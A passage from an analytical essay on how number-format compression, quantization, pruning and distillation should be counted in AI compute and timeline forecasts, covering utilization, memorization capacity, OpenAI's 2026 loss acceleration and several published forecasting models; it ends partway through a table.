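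A switch from BF16 to FP8 can speed up chips that a developer already owns, so this kind of work could still add useful capacity for a while if new chips became unavailable, for example because of export controls. Another commenter on Byrnes's post noted that engineers have to optimize their software again for each new chip, which makes it hard to say how much of a gain comes from the chip and how much from the software.

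Both sides can be right, because who caused a gain is a separate question from where to count it. A faster format takes work from both chip designers and numerical researchers, and no measurement can divide the credit between them. A forecast only has to count the gain once. The simplest method is to count the extra speed as physical compute and any change in model quality as algorithmic. Better 4-bit methods then count as algorithmic gains because they reduce the quality lost relative to BF16. Their benefit is limited because that loss can't fall much below zero.

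### Retraining GPT-3

Efficiency gains can be measured in hardware or in compute, and a forecaster who mixes the two can get a wrong total even when the total in each unit is correct. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, on 10,000 V100s for 14.8 days. An informal estimate from around the start of 2024 found that, about four years later, OpenAI could have trained a model of similar ability with 414 times less hardware but only 170 times less compute (median figures).

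The hardware figure is in chip-hours, adjusted for each chip's peak 16-bit speed. An hour on an H100 counts as 7.9 hours on a V100, so the 414x excludes the ordinary improvement in chips. The compute figure is in FLOP.

The two differ by a factor of 2.4 because some gains reduce the chip-hours needed for a given number of FLOP. GPT-3's training used only 19.6 percent of the chips' peak speed. Later developers reached 40 percent or more, and some gained further speed from 8-bit formats.

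The correct way to combine these figures with compute growth depends on the unit. Suppose a developer at that time trained a model on 50,000 H100s for 100 days at 50 percent utilization. That run would use 267 times as much hardware as GPT-3, again adjusted for peak speed, and 668 times as much compute.

| Growth in resources | Efficiency gain | Effective compute relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
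| 267x hardware | 414x, in chip-hours | about 111,000x |
| 668x compute | 170x, in FLOP | about 114,000x |
| 668x compute | 414x, in chip-hours | about 277,000x (counts utilization and formats twice) |

The two consistent calculations agree to within 3 percent. The mixed calculation is about 2.4 times too high because the 668x figure already includes the improvement in utilization.

The 170x estimate is uncertain because it multiplies guesses about separate improvements, including 3.5x for methods that OpenAI had not published. The guesses allow for some overlap between improvements, but small-scale experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues suggest that the overlap can be large. The estimate excludes gains from training on GPT-4's outputs, because a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from.

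### One account for each kind of compression

To avoid counting a gain twice, a forecaster can first measure physical compute as the number of operations a training run performs, in whatever format it uses. This equals the number of chips × training time × achieved speed per chip. The forecaster can then assign each kind of compression to only one of the three categories, hardware, data or algorithms.

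| Kind of compression | Where to count it | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Faster training in a low-precision format | Physical compute | Adding the speedup to algorithmic progress |
| Change in model quality caused by that format | Algorithms, usually as a factor below 1 | Ignoring it because benchmark scores look similar |
| Training with some weights at zero | Physical compute for the operations performed, algorithms for the effect on quality per operation | Using the chip's "sparse" peak speed, which counts skipped operations |
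| Quantizing a trained model | Inference cost | Reducing the training compute |
| Pruning a trained model | Inference cost | Applying 6ND to the remaining parameters |
| Distillation | Data, in a separate rate for catch-up progress | Adding it to the frontier rate, or leaving out the teacher when estimating total cost |

For the illustrative FP4 run from earlier, the forecaster records the 2.1x speedup under physical compute and the effective-parameter multiplier of 0.7 under algorithms, for a net gain of about 1.5x. Someone who had already counted the operations at FP4 speed and then multiplied by a reported "1.5x algorithmic gain from FP4" would count the speedup twice and get 3.2x.

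A forecaster who starts from H100-equivalents should account for a change in number format when converting chips into training compute, and should not also adjust the rate of algorithmic progress for it.

Forecasts need a separate rate for distillation because it helps developers behind the frontier much more than those at it. When a leading developer uses a stronger private model to generate training text for a public one, distillation reduces the compute needed to train the public model, but the total should include the compute used to train the private model.

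When quantization speeds up text generation for reinforcement learning, the run performs more operations in the same time, so physical compute already includes the gain.

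## Whether the gains have been steady and how much room is left

A forecaster who extends an efficiency trend assumes that it has been steady and that something will keep driving it. Both assumptions need checking for compression separately from efficiency as a whole, because total efficiency could keep growing after compression stops contributing.

The best-known estimate of gains in total efficiency can't show whether they have been steady, because Ho and colleagues assume a constant rate and estimate only its size. A burst of progress followed by a lull could give the same average.

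### Steps that average into a trend

A developer gains from a new number format only once, when it switches. The gain looks like a trend only when averaged over many developers who switch at different times. For example, a format might make training 1.3 times as efficient and be adopted by half of all developers by year 3, about as quickly as they adopted earlier formats.

| Year | Share of developers using the format | Gain for one developer that switches in year 3 | Average gain, all developers |
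|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00x | 1.00x |
| 1 | 10% | 1.00x | 1.03x |
| 2 | 30% | 1.00x | 1.08x |
| 3 | 50% | 1.30x | 1.14x |
| 4 | 70% | 1.30x | 1.20x |
| 5 | 90% | 1.30x | 1.27x |
| 6 | 100% | 1.30x | 1.30x |
| 7 | 100% | 1.30x | 1.30x |

From year 1 to year 5 the average grows by 5 percent a year, although no single developer's growth follows that pattern. This growth stops in year 6 unless another format has arrived. If developers start adopting the next format before they have all adopted the previous one, the average can rise smoothly for a decade or more and still depend on a short list of formats.

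Replacing chips gradually also smooths the gains within one company, because older chips lack the newest format. Both effects smooth a forecast of the frontier less than a forecast of the industry, because only a few companies train the largest models and each tends to run its biggest training job on its newest chips.

### Evidence from the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, the small-model training contest described earlier, lets outsiders follow efficiency gains one at a time. Its public log lists the date, the training time and the main changes for each record. The first entry, from May 2024, took 45 minutes. By the end of January 2025, twenty further records had cut the time to 2.93 minutes, a 15-fold speedup. The table sorts those twenty by their main change.

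| Main change | Records | Combined speedup | Share in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model design, including attention | 12 | 5.2x | 60% |
| Optimizer and training settings | 4 | 2.1x | 26% |
| Faster software | 2 | 1.3x | 9% |
| Lower precision | 2 | 1.1x | 5% |

The sorting is approximate because many records combined several changes. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* used the language model Claude to sort a longer list, and model design was again the largest category.

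The first of the two low-precision records, in November 2024, switched the model's activations to BF16 and cut the time from 8.2 to 7.8 minutes. The second, in January 2025, used FP8 for the output layer, and the time fell from 3.40 to 3.14 minutes. That entry also changed the learning rate and adjusted the model's outputs, so FP8 cut the time by 8 percent at most. The output layer has about 39 million weights, roughly 30 percent of the weights used in matrix multiplications. If it also took 30 percent of the time, doubling its speed would have saved 15 percent, about twice the recorded drop.

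The software and precision records in the table already come to 1.4x by January 2025, more than the 1.1x that *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* attributes to faster operations over the whole contest. Both figures could be right, because a change that removes operations often leaves smaller or less regular ones, which the chip runs less efficiently. The 1.1x is net of these losses, and it depends on rough FLOP counts that AI models estimated from the log.

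The gains per record have shrunk. Up to record 12, each new record cut the time by 18 percent on average, and the next nine cut it by 6 percent each. An informal statistical test also puts a break at record 12, when a new attention method reduced the time from 7.2 to 5.0 minutes.

Smaller steps don't have to mean slower progress, though. The nine small records came within ten weeks and together made training 1.7 times as fast. After that, nobody set a new record for almost four months. The total gain later reached roughly 30x, and *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that the pace has recently picked up. So progress in this contest came in bursts, and even the slowdown of early 2025 turned out to be temporary. (The log leaves out failed attempts. If entrants now try more ideas for each one that works, returns to effort have fallen further than the records suggest.)

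The same analysis converts the 30x into 1.61x a year. It counts seven years, from GPT-2's release in 2019, because the contest began with a GPT-2 design. Counting only the two years since the contest began would give 5.5x a year. The longer period makes more sense, since entrants were partly collecting ideas that researchers had published since 2019, but averaging over it makes progress look steady whether or not it was. At 1.61x a year, efficiency would have risen 6.7-fold from 2019 to 2023, whereas the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* imply 2.85-fold. Some of the difference may come from tricks that work only on small models, which the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, suspects several entries use.

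### How far the bits can fall

Three halvings take a number from 32 bits to 4, and two more take it to 1. If chips doubled in speed with each halving, the first three would make them 8 times faster and the last two another 4 times faster. But a format speeds up only part of a training run. In the earlier example, where that part took 70 percent of the BF16 time, a run in 4 bits takes 0.475 times as long as in BF16, and a run in 1 bit would take 0.30 + 0.70/16 = 0.344 times as long.

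Going from 4 bits to 1 would therefore make the run only 1.4 times as fast, even if the model lost no quality.

With current methods, the net gain over BF16 is 1.6x at 4 bits, but there is a net loss at 2 bits (0.75x) and a large one at 1 bit (0.2x). These figures combine these times with the effective-parameter multipliers of Frantar and colleagues. Researchers may raise the multipliers, as they have already done at 4 bits. At most, they could achieve a 1-bit method with no loss of quality, which in this example would be worth 2.9x over BF16, compared with 2.1x for a perfect 4-bit method.

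Software can store weights in less than one bit each, on average, by dividing them into groups and storing each group as a reference to a shared list of patterns. The amount of information the weights can hold has a firmer limit. N weights of P bits each have 2^(N × P) possible settings, so together they can hold at most N × P bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information models store in practice by training them on biographies of invented people, so they could calculate exactly how much information the text contained. The models stored about 2 bits of facts per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not reduce the 2-bit capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

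A model with fewer weights can therefore hold more facts than a more heavily rounded model that takes up the same memory. In 5 gigabytes, a developer can fit 10 billion weights at 4 bits or 5 billion at 8 bits. By these figures, the 4-bit model would hold about 7 billion bits of facts and the 8-bit model about 10 billion. This applies to models that already store as many facts as they can and have not been retrained after rounding. A model with spare capacity loses less when it is rounded.

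Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings instead. These have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. The models memorized about 3.5 bits per parameter when trained in BF16 and 3.8 in FP32. Doubling the bits per parameter raised capacity by only 9 percent, which helps explain why developers could move from 32 bits to 16 with so little loss. There is much less room below 4 bits. A model that had memorized 3.5 bits per parameter could not be stored in 2-bit weights without losing at least 43 percent of that information.

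A 70-billion-parameter model filled to a capacity of 2 bits of facts per parameter holds 140 billion bits, or 17.5 gigabytes. Its weights take up 35 gigabytes in a 4-bit format, so even an ideal method could shrink the 4-bit version by only another factor of 2 before the model lost facts.

None of this sets a minimum on how many parameters a developer needs. Pruning removes parameters, distillation trains a model with fewer, and a new architecture may get better answers from the same number. A general method for solving equations may also take far less information to store than thousands of separate facts. That would fit the finding in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that models of a given size have improved at reasoning but hardly at all at recalling facts. A model that can search for facts also doesn't have to store as many.

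The capacity results don't limit training efficiency either, because they concern what a finished model can hold. A developer might still find a way to train the same model with far fewer operations.

### The dispute between Dettmers and Fu

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who helped to develop LLM.int8(), argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) that the hardware gains are nearly exhausted. Dettmers writes that chips stopped getting much better for their cost around 2018, and that later gains came from features that designers could add only once, including 16-bit formats, tensor cores, faster memory, 8-bit formats and finally 4-bit formats. He expects future designs mainly to trade speed for memory savings, or the reverse.

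Dettmers writes elsewhere that he switched to coding agents in August 2024 partly because quantization research was "hitting diminishing returns". By then, chip designers were adopting the findings. According to Dettmers, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips implement in hardware what the research had found about the best number of bits for inference.

Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes a reply from Dan Fu, who leads the cloud company's research on kernels (low-level chip programs). Fu argues that developers are far from fully using the chips they have. Leading training runs, such as those of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often reach only about 20 percent utilization, and inference is often in single digits. Training in FP4 would bring further gains. Fu also says that models lag behind the hardware, because developers trained the models of 2025 on older chips and had yet to use clusters of 100,000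 or more of the newest ones.

The two debated on a podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?*, in January 2026. The episode's outline lists the same positions, then some agreement that AI's impact depends on how useful it is and how widely people adopt it.

Fu's 20 percent utilization figure depends on the number format. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for pretraining DeepSeek-V3, on chips with the H100's peak speed. Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by that time gives 344 trillion operations per second per chip, which is 17 percent of the FP8 peak but 35 percent of the BF16 peak. Much of the unused speed in Fu's figure is therefore FP8 gain that DeepSeek had not achieved. Switching the same chip to a faster format lowers utilization again and adds more theoretical unused speed.

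The unused speed is also hard to reach. In the published figures discussed earlier, large runs stayed between 30 and 46 percent of the BF16 peak for six years. Raising utilization from 20 to 46 percent would make training 2.3 times as fast. Chips take about 2.7 years to gain that much at the 36 percent annual rate for a fixed format, and developers can make this gain in utilization only once. In inference, utilization is often low because the chip is waiting for data from memory, so using the idle circuits requires larger batches or smaller weights.

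Dettmers and Fu thus disagree partly about how large the remaining gains are. Fu gives good reasons to think they are larger than Dettmers allows, but each can be made only once.

Developments in number formats in 2026 mostly fit both accounts. NVIDIA pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra in FP4, so developers were still benefiting from a gain that Dettmers had listed as already in the hardware. None of the large training runs discussed here used fewer than 4 bits. Dettmers's broader point about chips looks too strong, because 16-bit speed grew by 37 percent a year between the H100 and Blackwell Ultra. However, most of that growth came from putting more transistors on each chip, which buyers pay for.

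Dettmers's conclusion about AI progress as a whole has done worse, since gains from other sources continued. The coding company Magic reports one example in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). Magic matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times fewer FLOP, roughly half of what GPT-3 took. The multiple varies with the test and the model:

| Text Magic used for testing | Compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro | Compared with Nemotron 3 Ultra |
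|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48x | 47x |
| Research papers | 45x | 35x |
| Mathematical reasoning | 127x | 15x |

Part of the advantage may exist because the other developers chose to use extra training compute to get models that need less compute to run. Still, the gain is measured in FLOP, so low-precision arithmetic didn't produce it, and a lack of smaller number formats would not have prevented it.

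### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

The most striking evidence about the pace of progress in 2026 is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. He describes pretraining as "training a compressor", by which he means a program that predicts text.

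The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, each tested on the same set of code from OpenAI's codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the models' losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. The probability that a model typically gave to the correct next token therefore rose at a rate of about 2 percent a year in the first period and 17 percent a year in the second.

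At these rates, the loss fell by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, and by 0.12 in the next nine months. The exact size of the break depends on the fit. METR now gives a range of 4 to 10 times faster instead of a single figure of 7, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) from the Swedish news site Techkoll.

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up after a delay. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) writes that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Further improvements within five or six months could then come from applying accumulated ordinary research and using computing capacity the company already had. gw doesn't claim to be certain of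 this, but thinks other explanations should have to beat it.

If gw is right, the rate after February is a poor guide to the future, and the average over the whole period would be a better one. That average is about 0.19 in four years, or just under 0.05 a year, which is twice the earlier rate but less than a third of the later one.

Data from Anthropic fit this explanation fairly well. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports METR's finding that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear. METR suggests that this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. Delayed scaling would predict a smaller change at a company whose progress had not stalled. The two companies used different test data, so the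 curves can't be compared directly.

A second possibility is that research has sped up, perhaps with help from AI. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks better compute efficiency is a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Delayed scaling and faster research could both be true. gw also attributes much of the jump to better methods, which OpenAI had developed over two years and then applied in a single model.

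The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could also be partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its set of test code is small. Another concern in Don't Worry About the Vase is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this. The newer tokenizer splits text into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict. Suppose a model has a total loss of 100 on a passage. If the old tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens, the loss per token is 0.40. If the new one splits it into 235, the loss per token is 0.43, although the model predicts the passage equally well. The difference is more than a year's progress at the rate before 2026.

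An uncorrected change of this kind would have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the trend in the earlier years look too flat. It would not explain why the loss fell so quickly in 2026.

Ord also objects that newer models train on more code, so a test on code may exaggerate their general improvement. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence against this. Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on code, web pages and a mixture of other text. The three measures agreed closely, and the choice between them made little difference to the results. But OpenAI may have changed its training data in ways that the developers of open models did not.

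According to Techkoll, two general measures of capability show no break in early 2026: METR's index and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Three METR researchers propose that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, so benchmark scores can rise while the loss barely changes. For example, Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability, largely because o3 had much more reinforcement learning.

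Ivanov's results support the same conclusion. Among open models with the same loss, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the 13.3 points a year at the open-weight frontier. A large part of progress therefore doesn't show up in pretraining loss.

Capability trends have also changed slope at different times in different companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that the slope of OpenAI's ECI trend roughly doubled around the introduction of reasoning models in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The two doublings did not combine to make the industry's frontier advance four times as fast. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both changes and that Anthropic adopted it later. If so, a forecaster who treated the second change as a new acceleration of the whole field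 would be too optimistic.

### Why loss data cannot isolate compression

OpenAI's chart plots loss against date. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see loss plotted against training FLOP instead, which would separate larger runs from more efficient ones. That plot still would not isolate the effect of number formats, because the extra operations that a faster format allows would look like any other increase in compute.

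A rough calculation does give a limit on how much a new format could have contributed. Under the scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues, the reducible part of the loss (everything above E) shrinks as compute to the power −0.178, if parameters and data grow in balance. Moving from BF16 to FP4 was worth about 1.5x in the earlier example, so it would remove

1 − 1.5^(−0.178) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percent of the reducible loss. For that to account for the whole fall of 0.12, the reducible loss would have to be about 1.7 per token. The actual figure is probably much lower. Magic measured leading open models at about 0.2 bits per byte on private code, which is a total loss of about 0.55 per token if a token averages four bytes. Seven percent of 0.55 is less than 0.04.

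So even if OpenAI had moved from BF16 to FP4 at exactly that time and put all the extra speed into a larger run, the switch would explain at most about a third of the fall. The true share would be smaller, because part of the 0.55 is irreducible. The calculation gives only a rough estimate, since the exponent comes from web text and Magic's code is not OpenAI's, but it suggests that most of the acceleration came from something other than number formats.

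The other forms of compression hardly appear in the record. Quantizing or pruning a finished model for users doesn't change the base model's loss, and distillation mainly helps models smaller than those at the frontier. Measuring what compression contributed would require OpenAI to publish the number format, FLOP and chip-hours for each run, and someone to repeat part of a run in a second format, as NVIDIA did with Nemotron 3 Ultra.

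## Putting compression into a forecast

Compression's contribution to capability can't be measured from public data, so a forecaster has to estimate it from how much compression lowers the cost of an activity, how much that activity improves capability, and how fast everything else is growing. When everything else is growing fast, a gain that looks large on its own can amount to only a few weeks of progress.

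### From cheaper computation to more capable AI

Compression affects a capability forecast most directly through pretraining. A developer who trains in a faster number format can use the savings for a larger run, which raises the effective compute of the strongest base model they can afford. In the earlier example, the gain was about 1.5x for moving from BF16 to FP4 and about 1.1x for moving from FP8 to FP4.

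Reinforcement learning benefits from faster inference as well as faster training. Suppose that generating text takes 70 percent of a run's time and that 8-bit inference doubles its speed. The run then takes 0.30 + 0.70/2 = 0.65 of the original time, making it about 1.5 times as fast. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) attributes most of the improvement between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 to reinforcement learning, for which OpenAI reported using ten times as much compute in o3. On a logarithmic scale, a 1.5x speedup is less than a fifth of that tenfold increase. The post also suggests that a shortage of useful training tasks was holding reinforcement learning back in 2025, and faster text generation would not fix that.

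Cheaper inference also lets a model reason for longer or try a task several times. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 20 percent of independent attempts. If quantization halves the price of an attempt, the same money buys two, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8² = 36 percent. With four attempts, the chance is 59 percent. Repeated attempts help only if the right answer can be recognized, so they work best in programming and mathematics, where software can often check the result. Real attempts also tend to fail for similar reasons, which lowers the benefit.

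A fourth route is to run more copies of a model, including copies that do AI research. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many agents the hardware produced from 2025 through 2027 could run. They convert projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the scarcest component, into a number of NVIDIA GB300 chips, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once. With today's most capable models, the agents could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, which could work as many hours as 8 billion employees because agents work nights and weekends.

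The choice of model therefore changes the number of agents by a factor of 11 to 57. Rounding weights from 16 bits to 4 speeds up generation by at most 4x, and by less when a provider serves many users from each chip. But providers would probably use whatever compute they save. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

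A forecast that counts the extra output from quantizing a finished model as a gain in effective compute would overstate the model's quality. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* speculates about how an AI company could divide up a tenfold gain in effective compute once its models match top human experts. One possible division is 3 times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and an improvement in quality of about 1.2 standard deviations among human professionals. By that rule, a doubling gives 1.4 times as many copies, 1.07 times the speed and 0.36 standard deviations of improvement. Quantizing a finished model so that each chip produces twice as many tokens instead gives twice as many copies of the same or slightly worse quality.

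Finally, compression widens access to existing capabilities, which Pilz, Heim and Brown call the access effect. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Compression was only one reason the attacks were cheap, but an attacker needs only an adequate model at a low price, so a forecast of misuse should give cheap inference and distillation much more weight than a forecast of the frontier does. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites a finding that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. That rate suits a forecast of access, but applying it to the frontier would repeat the mistake about catch-up rates described earlier.

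### How published forecasts treat efficiency

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report set the pattern for many later forecasts. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain. She then converted expected algorithmic progress into extra training compute and estimated when the total would be large enough. Her median estimate was 2050. Epoch AI notes that this may have been more than a decade too late, because Cotra underestimated progress in software.

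Epoch AI later published an interactive model with a similar design. It has four adjustable parts: spending on training, hardware price-performance, algorithmic progress and the compute required. Spending times price-performance gives physical FLOP, and algorithmic progress converts that into effective FLOP. The price-performance trend can include the gain from a faster number format only if it follows chips from one format to the next. If the trend holds the format fixed, the forecaster has to add the gain from switching formats separately.

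Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model added feedback from AI to research. It divides hardware and software research into many tasks, estimates how many of them AI can do at each level of effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency), and converts the resulting research effort into better efficiency. *GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, also separates hardware research from software research, and it divides compute between training and inference. That division lets a forecaster count a compression gain in inference without also counting it as a gain in training. Davidson's model originally predicted artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost everything) in 2040. With newer data on compute and algorithms, it gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, while GATE's median settings give 2034.

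Neither spending times price-performance nor software efficiency times training compute has a separate factor for number formats. A forecaster has to include the effect of a new format in one of the existing factors, and can easily neglect to state which one.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the compute supplement to the April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, measures chips in H100-equivalents, defined by "processing performance" relative to the H100. The definition doesn't name a number format, and for Blackwell Ultra the choice of format changes the number of H100-equivalents by a factor of 3. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* avoids this ambiguity by specifying 8-bit operations. Compute totals for training runs need a specified format for the same reason.

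The Redwood Research post counts lower precision as algorithmic progress, along with other improvements to training code. It estimates that training compute will grow 3.5x a year, with spending growing 2.6x and FLOP per dollar 1.35x. Algorithmic progress adds an estimated 4.5x, for a combined growth of about 16x a year. The post doesn't specify a number format for the FLOP-per-dollar estimate.

It is unclear whether the post's figures include the speedup from lower precision. If the 1.35x holds the format fixed, the speedup has to be part of the 4.5x. But the 4.5x is a judgement that starts from Epoch AI's estimate of 3x a year. That estimate comes from a study that counted FLOP and could not detect faster operations, so the speedup may be missing from both figures. The post also mentions Epoch AI's trend in the compute of actual training runs, which is also 4.5x a year. That trend already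 includes any extra operations that faster formats allowed, so a forecaster who used it and also added lower precision under algorithms would count those operations twice.

The timelines supplement to *AI 2027* and its successor, the AI Futures Model of December 2025, instead set the requirement by extrapolating METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. The newer model converts this trend into the effective compute needed to automate coding, then simulates how compute, human researchers and AI research assistants raise software efficiency. The model's overview does not mention number formats. The model assumes that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms, and it leaves out the automation of hardware research.

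The successor's median date for a superhuman coder was up to five years later than the original's, mostly because it models research differently. The original implicitly assumed that software gains do not get harder to find, so if AI made software research twice as fast, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever.

| Change to the model | Effect on the median date |
|---|---|
| Less acceleration from AI before full automation of coding, including diminishing returns | about 2 years later |
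| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon trend | about 1 year later |
| Slower growth in compute and research staff | about 1 year later |
| Compute for experiments as a limit on research | about 1 year later |

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to set the requirement, using either company revenue or coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A simplified version of the uplift method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months for the part of the uplift above 1, and an uplift of 20x for full automation. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The calculation has no term for compute or efficiency, so any contribution from number formats is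 included in the doubling time and not shown separately.

The August update also changed the forecasting model so that a software improvement takes effect only after a developer trains a new system with it. A better method of training in 4 bits has the same delay, because it doesn't improve an AI model that has already finished training.

In November the forecasts shifted to much earlier dates, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3x to 3x, and attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by 1.7x, which matches 2^0.8. Three months earlier,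 even the most aggressive of their model forecasts had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at less than 4 percent.

All the forecasters now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, an AI system that can replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several extend a recent trend, such as the share of research tasks that AI performs at Anthropic or how well models choose research directions. These methods contain no separate estimate of efficiency, so they avoid counting a number format twice, but they cannot show what would happen if one source of efficiency ran out.

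Cotra's view has moved even further since 2020. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra concludes that Anthropic has probably already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and notes that a naive extrapolation would imply superintelligence within a year.

### A worked forecast

Suppose that physical compute, measured at a fixed number format, grows 4x a year, and that software efficiency grows 3x. Effective compute then grows 4 × 3 = 12x a year. A new number format arrives and, after any loss of quality, doubles effective compute once. (Two is a generous round number.)

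The gain is easiest to judge as the time the rest of the trend would take to match it:

time = ln 2 / ln 12 = 0.28 years, or about 3.3 months

If developers adopt the format gradually over 3.5 years, it multiplies effective compute by an extra 2^(1/3.5) = 1.22 a year. This raises growth in effective compute from 12x to 14.6x a year, an 8 percent increase in the logarithmic growth rate. After 3.5 years, growth returns to 12x a year, but effective compute stays twice as high as it would have been without the format.

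The table compares this with two mistakes. The first is counting the doubling under both hardware and software. The second is continuing the extra 1.22x a year after adoption has finished.

| Years from now | No new format | One doubling | Counted twice | Extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12x | 14.6x | 17.8x | 14.6x |
| 3.5 | 5,990x | 12,000x | 23,900x | 12,000x |
| 10 | 6.2 × 10^10 | 1.2 × 10^11 | 2.5 × 10^11 | 4.5 × 10^11 |

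Counting the doubling twice makes the forecast 2 times too high from year 3.5 onwards, which brings every later milestone forward by 3.3 months. Extrapolating the doubling makes the forecast 3.6 times too high by year 10, or 6.2 months early. Making both mistakes, by applying growth of 1.22x a year to each factor indefinitely, makes it 26 times too high by then, or almost 16 months early.

Extrapolating this rate also requires formats that developers are unlikely to have. Ten years would bring 2.9 doublings. If each came from halving the number of bits, a developer starting at 4 bits would reach about half a bit per number. The ceilings in the previous section make such a gain in training speed very unlikely.

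Gradual adoption reduces the effect on nearer dates. If a milestone requires 1,000 times today's effective compute, developers reach it in 33.4 months without the new format and in 30.9 months, on average, with it. They save only 2.5 months because their average gain by then is 1.7x. A leading developer that switches its main training run at the start reaches the milestone the full 3.3 months sooner.

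All of this assumes that the 4x trend is for a fixed format. If it came from operations that developers actually performed, it would already include past switches to smaller formats. Suppose those switches contributed 1.22x a year. Physical compute at a fixed format would then be growing 3.3x a year, and effective compute would grow 9.8x a year, not 12x, once the switching stopped. In that case, the forecaster should add nothing for the new format but should slow the trend when adoption ends. Failing to slow it produces the same 3.6-fold error after ten years, equal to nearly 7 months of growth at the slower rate.

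### The same forecast with current growth rates

Current estimates of physical growth differ because they measure different things. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. Bogaart and colleagues find that the capacity added each quarter has grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024. Leading companies are growing faster than the industry, and Epoch AI expects H100-equivalent capacity at OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about 4x in a year. None of these figures measures the growth of the largest training run, since companies also use their chips for experiments and for serving users. A forecast of that run therefore needs an assumption about its share of a company's capacity.

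A trend in H100-equivalents leaves out changes of format, so the forecaster can add a doubling to the 4x without counting it twice.

For software, the table uses the earlier 3x, Redwood Research's 4.5x, and Ho's guess for Epoch AI of 10x a year, with its 80 percent range of 2x to 50x. The last column shows how much too early a forecast would place a milestone after wrongly extrapolating the doubling for ten years.

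| Assumptions | Physical growth | Software growth | Effective growth | A doubling is worth | Error after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
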